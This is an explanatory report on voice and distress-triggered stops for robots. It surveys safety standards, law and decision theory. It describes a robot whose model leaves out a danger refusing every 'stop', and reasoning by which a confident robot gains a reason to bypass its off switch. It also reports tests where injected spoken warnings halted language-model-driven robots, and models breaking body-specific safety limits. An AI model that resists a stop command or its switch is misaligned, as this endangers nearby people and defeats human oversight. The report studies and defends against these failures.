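Across all models and prompts, "robot must stop immediately" caused a halt in 33.9% of trials, "stop" in 10.4% and "please stop i am scared" in 7.8%. Most of these prompts told the models to be cautious, so the rates would be higher in a robot without that instruction. The order is still worrying, because a frightened person is more likely to shout "stop" or say that they are scared than to give a complete, formal command.

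Descriptions of a hazard had less effect than commands. A warning about a hand in the workspace caused a halt in 3.2% of trials, and a warning about a spill did so in 2.4%, perhaps because the picture showed neither. A warning about an overheating motor, which wouldn't be visible in a picture, caused a halt in 10.9%. Checking a warning against the picture is sensible when the picture shows the whole scene, but the robot's own arm may hide a trapped hand.

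The two models from Chinese laboratories, Qwen and InternVL, responded most strongly to Chinese. Without a defence, a phrase meaning "stop immediately" halted Qwen in up to 100% of trials and InternVL in 81.3%. Gemini and GPT-5-Nano responded most strongly to English. A manufacturer that tests its robot only in the model's strongest language will therefore overestimate how well the robot obeys people who speak other languages.

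Two different warnings usually had more effect than one warning repeated. The table averages the results of the four models for the six strongest phrases:

| Warnings in the transcript | Robot halted |
|---|---|
| One | 61.8% |
| The same one twice | 56.5% |
| Two different ones | 82.5% |
| The same one three times | 53.0% |
| Three different ones | 90.8% |

Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. If one person shouts "stop" and another reports smoke, something is probably wrong. Hearing "stop" again adds less evidence, because it may come from the same person or the same transcription error. The models' written reasoning fits this view. When they halted after two different warnings, 63% of their explanations referred to at least two types of signal, compared with 46% when they halted after a repeated warning.

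The models might also have halted more often only because a second phrase gave them another chance to react to a strong one. To test this, the researchers compared pairs of stop commands with pairs of one command and one hazard. The mixed pairs caused halts slightly more often (31.3% against 28.0%), and the gap grew with three phrases (45.3% against 37.6%). This supports the idea that commands and hazards act as independent evidence, but the difference between the pairs is small, and the researchers call the idea a hypothesis. Gemini halted almost as often for one warning repeated (75.0%) as for two different warnings (77.5%).

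Treating separate warnings as stronger evidence is sound only if they come from separate sources, and a plain transcript doesn't show whether they do. The same habit can also make a robot less likely to stop for someone in real danger. People in trouble tend to shout "stop, stop, stop", and Qwen's halt rate fell from 70.0% when a warning was given once to 43.3% when the same warning was given three times.

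All these results come from simulated decisions. The researchers put the phrases directly into the transcript, so the tests did not include noise, distance or speech recognition errors, and no physical robot had to brake. They tested no defences outside the prompt, and newer models may respond differently. They also note that anyone close enough to play sounds to a robot could block its path or unplug it instead. For a single robot, false warnings therefore add little to what a vandal can already do.

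### How false stops lead to disabled safeguards

Even when a false stop hurts nobody, it can make the next real one less likely to work, because staff may get used to restarting the robot without looking, or switch the function off. If each false stop took three minutes to clear and there were ten in a shift, workers would lose half an hour per shift and have a reason to unplug the microphone.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people disable spoken stops, but researchers have studied older safeguards. The German study *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) looked at how often people bridge or remove machines' protective devices, and why. According to AIChE's *Safety Minute*, the team examined 200 machines and surveyed 1,000 safety experts.

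The best-known estimate of how often people defeat safeguards is 37%, but later accounts differ on what it measures. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, describes it as the share of stationary industrial machines whose safeguards people defeat permanently or at times. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, a German commission on safety standards, describes it as the share of protective devices that are defeated. The figure dates from 2006 and relies heavily on expert estimates, so it indicates rough scale rather than a current rate.

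Workers usually defeat safeguards to get their work done. DGUV's *New web portal* (2011) lists time pressure as a frequent motive. KAN adds that many machines can't be set up or checked for faults safely, and that people defeat safeguards on newer machines too. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory studied computer-controlled machine tools for two years and singled out poor machine design as a reason, according to *why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013).

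Safety experts blame defeated protective devices for a quarter of machinery accidents, according to *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019). New directives and standards have since required manufacturers to remove the incentives to defeat them, but DGUV says that experts in all industries still report the practice.

These figures cover guards and similar devices that get in the way of work, so they are only indirect evidence about false stops, though the motive for disabling a spoken stop would be much the same. A disabled spoken stop is harder to notice than a missing guard, because a visitor can't see that a microphone is unplugged. The robot should therefore show clearly whether it is listening for "stop", and a watchdog should treat a disconnected microphone as a fault. Technicians who need to talk beside the robot should have an approved mode for doing so, perhaps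 with the arm at low speed and a stop button in hand, so that they aren't tempted to improvise one.

### Remedies outside the prompt

If the robot checks whether a stop is genuine before it halts, the check delays every genuine stop, whereas a check after the halt delays only the restart. Remedies for false and malicious stops therefore suit an emergency only if any check comes after the halt.

| Remedy | What it helps against | Delay to a genuine stop |
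|---|---|---|
| Separate detector for stop words | Warnings that only a language model would act on | None |
| Camera or force check before the halt | Televisions, distant conversations | Length of the check, or no stop at all if the sensors miss the danger |
| The same check after the halt | Long interruptions | None |
| Speaker check before the halt | Strangers and recordings | Length of the check, or no stop at all for an unknown voice |
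| Slowdown before the halt | Ambiguous sounds | Length of the slowdown |
| Event log | Repeated misuse and faulty detectors | None |
| Penalties | Deliberate misuse | None in the machine, but people may hesitate |

A separate detector for the word "stop", such as the one in VoiceGuard, makes the decision instead of the language model. It stops the robot more dependably, and faster because it spends no time on acknowledgements. A remark about an overheating motor wouldn't trigger it, and the designer could tell the model to ignore background speech without losing the response to "stop". However, the robot would no longer respond to "my sleeve is caught", and a prankster who shouts "stop" would still halt it whenever the detector picked up the word.

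Steinberg and Gal recommend defences such as a classifier outside the language model, hardware interlocks, and voice verification before the text reaches the model. Their results suggest that separating the sources of instructions helps. The models halted in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials when the operator's instructions arrived as text and only background speech came through the microphone, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when everything came through the microphone.

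Sensor checks work better for deciding what to do after a halt than for deciding whether to halt. If the cameras show an empty room and the joint sensors detect no unusual force, a supervisor may be able to clear the stop in seconds. Requiring the same check before a halt could repeat the mistake of the Cruise car, whose software failed to locate the woman. Prompting a model to make the check could also increase halts instead of reducing them. Telling InternVL to compare warnings with the picture raised its halt rate from 45% to 71%.

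Speaker checks are better suited to restarts than to stops. Labeling the speakers in a transcript does little by itself to reduce how often a language model halts. When the transcript marked the operator as verified and the other voice as unknown, InternVL halted less often, but GPT-5-Nano halted about as often as without the labels, and Gemini and Qwen halted slightly more often. Rejecting a voice would have to be done by software outside the model.

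Slowing down while checking whether a stop signal is genuine is safer than checking at full speed. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres during a half-second check, but only about 3 centimetres at a quarter of that speed. If someone had to shout three times at one-second intervals, the arm would travel half a metre at full speed before it began to brake. Slowing down first is reasonable after a vague noise or a warning from across the room, but even 3 centimetres may be too far when someone within the arm's reach says "stop".

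If a person has to confirm an alarm, the robot should stop if that person doesn't respond. The European train standard published by BSI lets the driver keep the train moving after a passenger alarm, but the train stops automatically if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm. A robot that refers a distant shout to a supervisor could work the same way, giving the supervisor a second or two to respond.

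A log of stops helps the operator find out whether false ones come from one prankster, one badly placed television or one word that the detector keeps mishearing. To protect privacy, the robot could record only its position, its speed and a few seconds of sound around each stop. An operator that keeps such recordings should have to give them to the person who was in danger. Watson asked Waymo for the video of the attack on him, but the company refused, and Barmann reports that the police couldn't seek a warrant unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

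Penalties already exist, though mostly for damage or for misuse of a particular alarm. In August 2025, the San Francisco District Attorney announced four vandalism charges against a man who had allegedly damaged several Waymos, one with a passenger inside (*Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). Malicious use of a Greater Anglia train alarm can bring a fine of up to £1,000. India's railway law allows up to a year in prison for misusing the alarm chain, but this has evidently not ended the practice, since officials in the Delhi division held more than 5,100 people for it in 2025.

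Harsher penalties could also discourage people from stopping a robot when they are unsure whether an emergency is real. A warning about fines beside the stop button would have been unlikely to encourage passers-by to help the man trapped in the escalator near Boston. The law should punish people who stop a robot to rob or threaten someone, and operators should tell everyone else that they won't be penalized for an honest mistake.

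## What standards and laws require

A spoken command cannot count as an emergency stop today. Saying "stop" is a single human action, as ISO requires, but ISO 13850 also requires the device that triggers the stop to be "manually actuated", which rules out a microphone.

The latch is another obstacle. A person ends an emergency stop by disengaging the device, for example by twisting the button until it pops out, but after a spoken "stop" there is nothing to disengage. A robot maker could solve this with an electronic latch that only a switch on the robot releases, but the microphone would still not be manually actuated.

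ISO 13850 is a general standard, and a standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence where the two differ. The committee responsible for care robots could therefore accept a voice-operated emergency stop for people who can't use their hands, without waiting for a new edition of ISO 13850. It would first have to decide how many missed stop commands are acceptable.

### What a spoken stop can be instead

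Makers can add a spoken stop alongside the emergency stop button, and their duties depend on what they connect the spoken stop to. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In Europe, the binding rules will come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

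Besides the emergency stop, the regulation describes two ordinary stops. After a *normal stop*, the machine must cut the energy to its motors. An *operational stop* leaves the energy on, and the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill. For a humanoid standing at a table and handling things, the operational stop is a better response to a spoken "stop", because the robot needs power to stay upright.

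A maker could also treat the microphone as a protective device, which the regulation defines as any device, other than a guard, that reduces a risk. Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command", so the robot would have to halt if its microphone failed. The microphone watchdog would then be legally required as well as good practice.

A maker would struggle to defend treating the spoken stop as a convenience exempt from these duties if the manual tells patients to say "stop" when something hurts. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves to reduce a risk and whose failure could increase it. A patient who relies on saying "stop" may leave the button on the bedside table, so a failure of the spoken stop would increase the risk. Users must also be able to test safety functions, where applicable. For a spoken stop, this could mean saying "stop" each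 morning and checking that the arm halts.

Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A robot that registered the word "stop" but carried on because of a language model's assessment of the situation would seem to break this rule. But the regulation doesn't define a stop command, and a maker could argue that speech becomes one only when the recogniser accepts it. On that reading, missing a shout wouldn't break any rule about stop commands, although the maker would still have to address that risk in the risk assessment.

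### Industrial, care and balancing robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part covering the robot and another covering the finished installation. The standard requires both a manual emergency stop and a protective stop. An installer who wants an arm to react to a shout can connect a recogniser as an additional stop input, as Kiangala and Wang did in their simulation, but must keep the manual emergency stop.

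The previous edition of ISO 10218, from 2011, made performance level d the default for a robot's safety functions. A manufacturer could build a microphone, processor and relay to that level, but the level would not cover failures to recognize a spoken "stop".

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements, and devices that carry people. ISO later began revising it to cover service robots more generally. The standard provides for both emergency and protective stops. It doesn't cover medical devices, so two robots that lift people out of bed can fall under different rules if one maker sells its robot as a medical product and the other as a household aid.

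Neither standard was written for industrial robots that fall over without power. ISO is drafting one for them, *Robotics* (ISO/CD 25785-1), which covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to keep their balance. In June 2026 the draft was at stage 30.20, when committee members review and comment on it. National standards bodies still have to vote on later versions, so the requirements may change.

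According to its published scope, the draft will deal with all significant hazards, but the scope doesn't mention how such a robot should stop. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It would cover a Digit robot in a warehouse but not in a hospital lobby, where patients and visitors are less likely than warehouse workers to know where the stop button is. ISO plans a second part on installing these robots and refers makers of robots for other places to standards such as ISO 13482.

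### The emergency stop in EU law

The European Union requires machines to have at least one emergency stop device, with controls that are clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The rules on latching and restarting are much the same as ISO's. A spoken word is not a visible control, so it does not meet the EU's requirements or ISO's.

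Where necessary, the emergency stop must also trigger "safeguard movements" or allow someone to trigger them. This gives designers a legal basis for a stop that opens a gripper or lowers a patient to the bed. ISO 13850 also accepts a predetermined shutdown sequence and allows the stop to reverse a movement. A care robot that takes four seconds to lower a patient after someone presses the button can therefore comply, if the maker can show that this is the safest way to end the danger.

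The regulation exempts machines in which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures that the risk requires. A humanoid maker might claim this exemption if its robot could stop only by falling. Robots such as the G1, which came to a balanced standstill in all 12 of its communication-loss trials, weaken that argument.

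The clauses on power failure are harder for balancing robots to meet. A power interruption must not lead to a hazardous situation, and no moving part or object the machine is holding may fall. A humanoid whose battery dies is likely to break both rules. If the state of the art cannot meet an objective, the regulation requires the maker to come as close to it as possible. A robot that sits down before its battery runs out would come closer to meeting these rules.

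The instructions must describe the devices and means for "the immediate and gentle rescue of persons" who are already trapped. A manual release for the gripper would be an obvious example.

The regulation excludes motor vehicles that come under EU vehicle-approval law, so it would not govern how robotaxis like those of Cruise and Waymo stop. It also excludes household appliances that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and most home robots have a radio link. The regulation doesn't define a household appliance. A vacuum cleaner clearly is one, but a humanoid that both loads the dishwasher and helps someone out of bed is harder to classify.

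### Robots that travel

The regulation's rules on stopping, including the emergency stop clause, do not apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function". No clause therefore explicitly requires a delivery robot to have an emergency stop button for its wheels. If the robot has an arm, the arm still needs an emergency stop. When a humanoid carries a box, one set of rules applies to its legs and another to its arms.

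The European Union applies separate rules to movement instead of its emergency stop clause. Self-propelled machines must be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely on any ground and slope where the maker allows their use. A driver must have a main control for stopping and, where safety requires it, an independent emergency control in case the main one fails. An autonomous robot, which has no driver, must work inside a protected zone, detect people, animals and obstacles near it, or do both, depending on the risk assessment.

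Many makers will fit an emergency stop button anyway, because ISO 13850 applies to nearly all machines and customers expect one. But these rules rely on the robot to detect the person. If its sensors miss someone, as Cruise's did, a bystander who can see what is happening has no guaranteed way to stop the robot.

Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must also have a *supervisory function*, which lets a person at a distance receive information and order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate when this function isn't active, so a delivery robot that lost contact with its control room would have to stop.

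The supervisor may give these orders only while able to see the robot's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and while its protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for starting a robot, but applied literally to stopping, it would mean that a supervisor who hears a scream over the sound link while the camera is frozen is not allowed to halt the robot remotely. A better rule would require a clear view for every order except "stop".

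The rule for remotely driven robots is simpler. They must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if they receive a stop signal, detect a fault in a safety-related part, or receive no validation signal within a set time. The remotely driven wheelchair that Chandra and colleagues designed already meets the last requirement.

### Words and gestures

One clause of the Machinery Regulation mentions speech. As part of a list of ergonomic principles, it calls for autonomous machines, where relevant, to "respond to people adequately and appropriately", for example verbally through words and non-verbally through gestures, facial expressions or body movement.

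Grammatically, the clause's examples describe how the machine responds, so a robot that says "I'm moving to your left" and points would be doing what they describe. On this reading, the clause does not create a duty to obey a shouted "stop" or a raised hand. The clause also requires machines to tell operators what they are going to do and why, which supports this reading. The stated purpose of the list is to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress.

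Even on the narrower reading, a robot that kept talking while someone screamed would hardly be responding appropriately. A court or inspector could use the clause against a maker whose robot ignored obvious distress. But the clause sets no response time and doesn't require the robot to halt, so it is weak support for a spoken stop.

### Stops that depend on machine learning

A keyword spotter is a trained neural network, and the European Union has special rules for safety functions that use machine learning. If such a function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the maker must involve an independent assessment body in certifying it. It isn't clear whether this covers a network that stopped learning before it left the factory, because machine learning produced its behaviour but the network doesn't evolve in use.

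The limits of a safety function must come from the maker's risk assessment, and neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard. Suppose a television halts a robot ten times a day, and the robot gradually learns to require a louder "stop". It would make fewer false stops but might miss a patient who can only whisper, so the regulation would forbid this kind of learning. A carer could still record a personal stop word if the maker had planned for it and the ordinary words kept working.

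For autonomous machines with software-based safety systems, the control system must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These records could show whether a robot had detected a shout before an injury. But the requirement exists "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance to national authorities that make a reasoned request, so it gives the injured person no right to see the data.

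### The AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The phrase "a similar procedure" is broad enough to include a spoken command.

This power to stop the robot belongs to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A nurse in charge of a lifting robot might be one of them, but the patient being lifted probably isn't, and a visitor almost certainly isn't.

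The article no longer applies directly to most robots. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that leaves the rules for AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this change was long disputed and came at short notice. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

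The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months before it has to include the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. The delay will matter little for robot arms, which need an emergency stop anyway. The requirement matters more for robots that travel, because the emergency stop clause doesn't apply to them. If the Commission carries over the AI Act's wording on interruption without an exception for travel, the person overseeing a high-risk delivery robot would have to be able to stop its wheels as well as its arm.

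Robots that count as medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act. If their AI is high-risk, Article 14 applies to them from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also makes it harder for a manufacturer to present a spoken stop as a convenience feature. AI that serves only for user assistance or convenience, and has no bearing on safety, is excluded from the definition of a safety component. However the manufacturer describes it, AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

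### Detectors that infer fear

Detecting distress raises a legal problem that detecting the word "stop" does not. The AI Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use, with obligations from 2 December 2027, whether or not the software is part of a machine. A robot that infers fear from a voice could therefore come under Article 14, even though the rules for AI in machinery are now outside the Act. The Act also bans software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

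A stop triggered by distress has a good claim to the safety exception, as long as the employer doesn't also use the results to see which workers are nervous or unhappy. A designer can probably avoid the question by using a detector that doesn't infer emotions. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, don't count pain as an emotion, and they exclude software that detects a raised voice or a hand movement without inferring an emotion from it. A detector that slows the robot at any loud, rough sound is therefore legally simpler than one that labels the sound "fear". It also doesn't have to judge whether the sound expresses fear, which people often get wrong.

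### China's humanoid standards

China approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026. They take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), an interview with E Lei, whose organisation led drafting of the motion control part. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists one of the six with a number beginning "GB/T", which marks a recommended standard, while "GB" alone marks a mandatory one.

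The closest the interview comes to a stop rule is suggesting a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. A low speed reduces the harm from a late stop, but at this speed a robot with a stop as slow as the one Sangchai and colleagues built would still travel about 70 centimetres before the stop took effect.

Beijing Daily also reports that the robot must update its information about its own posture at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. These figures concern how smoothly the robot moves and balances. None of the published targets, which also include gripping a rigid object successfully at least 90% of the time, limits how long the robot may take to stop.

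Mandatory rules are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, a notice inviting comments until 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. These are proposals to write standards, so none is binding yet. One concerns ethics, and the others cover subjects including electrical safety, mechanical safety and data recording (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). A requirement for a physical stop would fit most naturally in the mechanical safety standard.

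The ethics standard would require users to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. This goes further than the European rules, which treat touch mainly as a source of injury. But the published outline covers only consent given beforehand. The final standard should also cover the withdrawal of consent, as the Canadian court's rule for doctors does.

The standard would also require a one-click switch that turns off the robot's emotional mode, ending the simulated affection but presumably leaving the motors running. If the switch is on the robot's body, it should look and feel nothing like the emergency stop, because a frightened person may hit the first button they find.

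A draft Chinese guideline calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards on safety governance (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

### Where the rules are silent

None of these rules limits the share of shouts a robot may miss or sets the noise level at which its maker must test it. Makers can advertise a "voice emergency stop" whether it works beside a compressor or only in a quiet bedroom. The phrase is also misleading under ISO 13850, and regulators could reasonably forbid it in advertising until a standard defines it.

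The rules also don't specify which languages a robot must recognise. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine's spoken warnings to be in a language that its users easily understand, as determined by each EU country. A robot sold in France may therefore have to warn people in French, but no clause requires it to respond to "arrête" ("stop").

The rules also largely leave out bystanders. The US crane rule requires a human operator to obey a stop signal from anyone, but neither the European nor the Chinese rules put a similar duty on a robot.

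| Rule | Robots covered | Required stop | Speech or distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 (2015) | Nearly all machines | Emergency stop that a person operates manually and that latches | A voice command doesn't meet the definition |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | Manual emergency stop and protective stop | No spoken substitute for the button |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, except medical devices | Emergency and protective stops | No spoken substitute for the button |
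| ISO/CD 25785-1 (draft) | Balancing robots in industry | Not stated in the published scope | Not mentioned in the published scope |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Most machines, but not robotaxis | Emergency stop, except for travel; remote stop by a supervisor where relevant | Words and gestures as ways for the machine to respond; no duty to halt |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, but most machinery only through later rules | "Stop" button or similar procedure for assigned overseers | No spoken stop required; separate rules on emotion recognition |
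| China's six recommended standards, from 1 April 2027 | Humanoids | None in the published descriptions | None in the published descriptions |
| China's proposed ethics standard | Humanoids in close contact with people | Off switch for the emotional mode only | Consent before intimate contact; no spoken stop in the outline |

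## Should the stop be unconditional?

European law may forbid a robot to override a stop command, but it doesn't settle whether a shout or a scream counts as one. Designers still have to decide whether a robot should halt at every such signal or assess it first. The argument for always halting runs as follows:

1. People near a robot often see a danger that the robot misses.
2. A needless stop costs little.
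3. A robot that weighs each command will sometimes refuse a stop that somebody needs.
4. The robot should therefore halt every time.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that wrongly refusing to stop does more harm in total than stopping needlessly. This is easy to accept for a cart in a corridor, but much harder for a robot holding a patient in the air.

### What people see and robots miss

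A passer-by might have seen the woman under the Cruise robotaxi after its software had lost track of her. But people also see dangers that don't exist. A visitor may shout when a robot arm swings towards a worker, unaware that the robot has measured the distance correctly and always stops the arm half a metre short.

The premise holds despite this objection because it doesn't require people to be right most of the time. A well-designed robot already halts for the dangers its own sensors detect. A shouted "stop" matters for dangers the sensors miss, where it may be the only warning the robot has.

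Checking first can also take too long. On 3 May 1962, a passenger train in Tokyo hit a derailed freight train, injuring 25 people. Passengers climbed out and walked along the neighbouring track. According to Masayuki Nakao's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima*, two operators in a signal station 100 metres away were so busy confirming and reporting the accident that they didn't stop the next train. It ran into the passengers almost six minutes later, and the disaster killed 160 people. Nakao, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, concludes that operators should stop traffic before finding out how serious an accident is.

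### When a stop does harm

Japanese National Railways drew the same conclusion and told crews to stop trains as soon as any accident happened, whatever its scale. Ten years later, on 6 November 1972, this rule contributed to another disaster. A dining car caught fire while a night express was in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long. The crew followed the manual and stopped the train 5.3 kilometres from one end. Smoke filled the tunnel, the power failed, and it took nearly 13 hours to bring all the survivors out. Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* gives the toll as 30 dead, all from carbon monoxide poisoning, and 714 injured. In 1969, another driver had taken a burning train out of the same tunnel before stopping, and nobody was hurt.

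The passengers who reported the fire in 1972 were right about the danger, but stopping immediately was the wrong response. It is the same kind of mistake for a robot to freeze while holding a patient or to cut the power to its legs in mid-stride. For these robots, the claim that a needless stop does little harm is false. Even when each needless stop is only a small nuisance, repeated stops can lead workers to unplug the microphone, and the robot then misses every real command.

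Defenders of the unconditional stop can reply that both problems depend on the design. A robot that lowers a patient to the bed does much less harm than one that freezes, and workers have less reason to disable a stop they can clear in seconds. This is a good reply for robots whose designers have found a safe way to stop, but it doesn't yet help a humanoid in the states from which the fallback controller failed in the simulations by Sun and colleagues.

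### How likely the danger has to be

Let p be the probability that someone is in a danger that halting would avert. L is the harm that halting would then prevent, and c is the cost of a needless stop, in the same units. If the robot carries on, the expected loss is pL. If it halts, the expected loss is (1 − p)c. Halting is therefore better when:

pL > (1 − p)c, which means p > c/(L + c)

The table assumes that a needed stop prevents a harm of 1,000 units. The costs are illustrative.

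| Robot and response | Cost of a needless response (c) | Respond if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cart halts in a corridor | 1 | 0.1% |
| Care robot gently lowers its patient | 5 | 0.5% |
| Care robot freezes with its patient in the air | 200 | 17% |

In the earlier example of a distress detector, about 0.9% of alarms were real, or nine in 1,000. A cart that halts at all 1,000 prevents 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 units of harm, and its false alarms cause 991 × 1 = 991. A care robot that freezes at all of them prevents the same 9,000 units, but its false alarms cause 991 × 200 = 198,200. A wheeled cart should therefore halt at any scream. A robot carrying a patient should slow down, keep hold of the patient and find out what is wrong. It should freeze at a scream only if something else, such as a sudden rise in force, suggests that its own patient is in danger.

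Lowering the patient would be justified at 0.9%, because it does much less harm than freezing. A gentler way to stop can therefore help as much as a better detector.

Even a cart needs a reasonably good detector. If one real event occurs per 1,000 hours, fewer than 0.1% of alarms are real once the detector raises about one false alarm an hour. The phone app that Sharma and colleagues tested raised 12 an hour, so a cart using it should slow down instead of halting.

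Designers have to guess most of these values, and there is no natural unit for comparing an injury with a delay. Rough guesses are still useful, because the highest threshold in the table is more than 100 times the lowest. The rule also accounts only for danger, but a patient who says "stop" because they no longer want the robot to touch them is entitled to a stop even if p is zero.

### The off-switch game

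Each time someone shouts, a robot could estimate the danger itself or leave the decision to the person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot whose only objective is to do what is best for a person has a reason to let that person switch it off.

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's uncertainty as a move by "Nature", which draws the action's value at random, and only the person knows the result.

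Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. The robot's choices have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a person who always judges correctly: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot is 90% sure that the action is good, but it still gains 5 on average by waiting, because the person would prevent the 10% of cases in which it loses 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who always judges correctly is never worse than acting at once, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes that the action could turn out either good or bad.

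Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 50 × e = 9 − 14e

This is more than 4 as long as e is below 5/14 (about 0.36), so in this example the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time.

An anxious person may stop every harmful action but also many good ones. If they stop a share f of the good actions, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − f), which is more than 4 until f reaches about 56%. So a supervisor who needlessly stopped half of the good actions would still be better than none.

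But the off-switch game doesn't support an unconditional stop, because the robot defers only while it considers the person reliable enough. If the robot is certain that its action is good, it calculates that a fallible person can only make the result worse, so it has a reason to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. However, a robot can also be certain and wrong, and a fixed stop works whether or not the robot's confidence is justified.

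A designer could try to make the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants defers more and achieves less, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Unlike a robot that hears a shout in a workshop, the game's robot asks before acting, and a person who doesn't switch it off has considered the action and approved it. Near a real robot, silence often means that nobody is looking, so the robot shouldn't take it as approval. The game also assumes that the robot serves the person's interests, which isn't true when the person is an attacker standing in front of a robotaxi.

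### Obeying people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) offers the best theoretical argument against unconditional obedience. It models a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot infers the person's preferences from these orders and can then either obey or act on the preferences it has inferred.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well by following its best estimate of what the person wants as by always obeying, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person commanding it, so strict obedience gives up some of the robot's potential value.

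The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations where the person cared about ten features of each action, robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

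Suppose a lifting robot's model covers speed, energy use and distance to the bed, but not whether the patient's arm is caught. In that model, finishing the lift is always better than halting. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this type follows an order only if some set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. It would therefore refuse every "stop" during a lift, even from a patient whose arm is caught.

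The remedy Milli and colleagues propose is for the robot to obey its first orders (ten in the simulations) while it checks how often its model can explain them. If the model fails too often, the robot keeps obeying. This suits everyday orders, but a robot may work for months before anyone needs an emergency stop, and by then it may no longer obey automatically. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

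It is hard to say how often current models would wrongly refuse. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) cites Google DeepMind tests in which the leading models of 2025 broke safety limits specific to a robot's body at least 30% of the time. Newer models may do much better. Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, a company that proposes its own certification scheme for robots.

Average accuracy would be a poor guide to whether a robot should be allowed to refuse a stop. A model that misreads the scene when it plans a movement will probably misread it again when it assesses the shout, so its wrong refusals would be concentrated among the stops that people need most.

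### Where "stop" differs from other orders

Robots have good reasons to refuse some orders. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. Most of them pose little difficulty for "stop":

| Condition | "Walk forward" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows how to do it | It may lack the skill | Every robot needs a way to stop |
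| It is physically able to | Something may block the path | Usually, though a humanoid may have to finish its step |
| The timing and priority are right | Another task may come first | An emergency stop overrides other tasks |
| The speaker's role obliges it to obey | Only some people may move the robot | Anyone may have noticed a danger |
| The action breaks no rule, such as one against causing harm | The robot may fall or hit someone | Only an unsafe way of stopping would |

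The designer can deal with the remaining difficulties beforehand by choosing a safe state that the robot can reach. A robot stays where it is whether it refuses to walk forward or obeys "stop", so for most robots it is consistent to allow them to refuse orders to move but never orders to stop.

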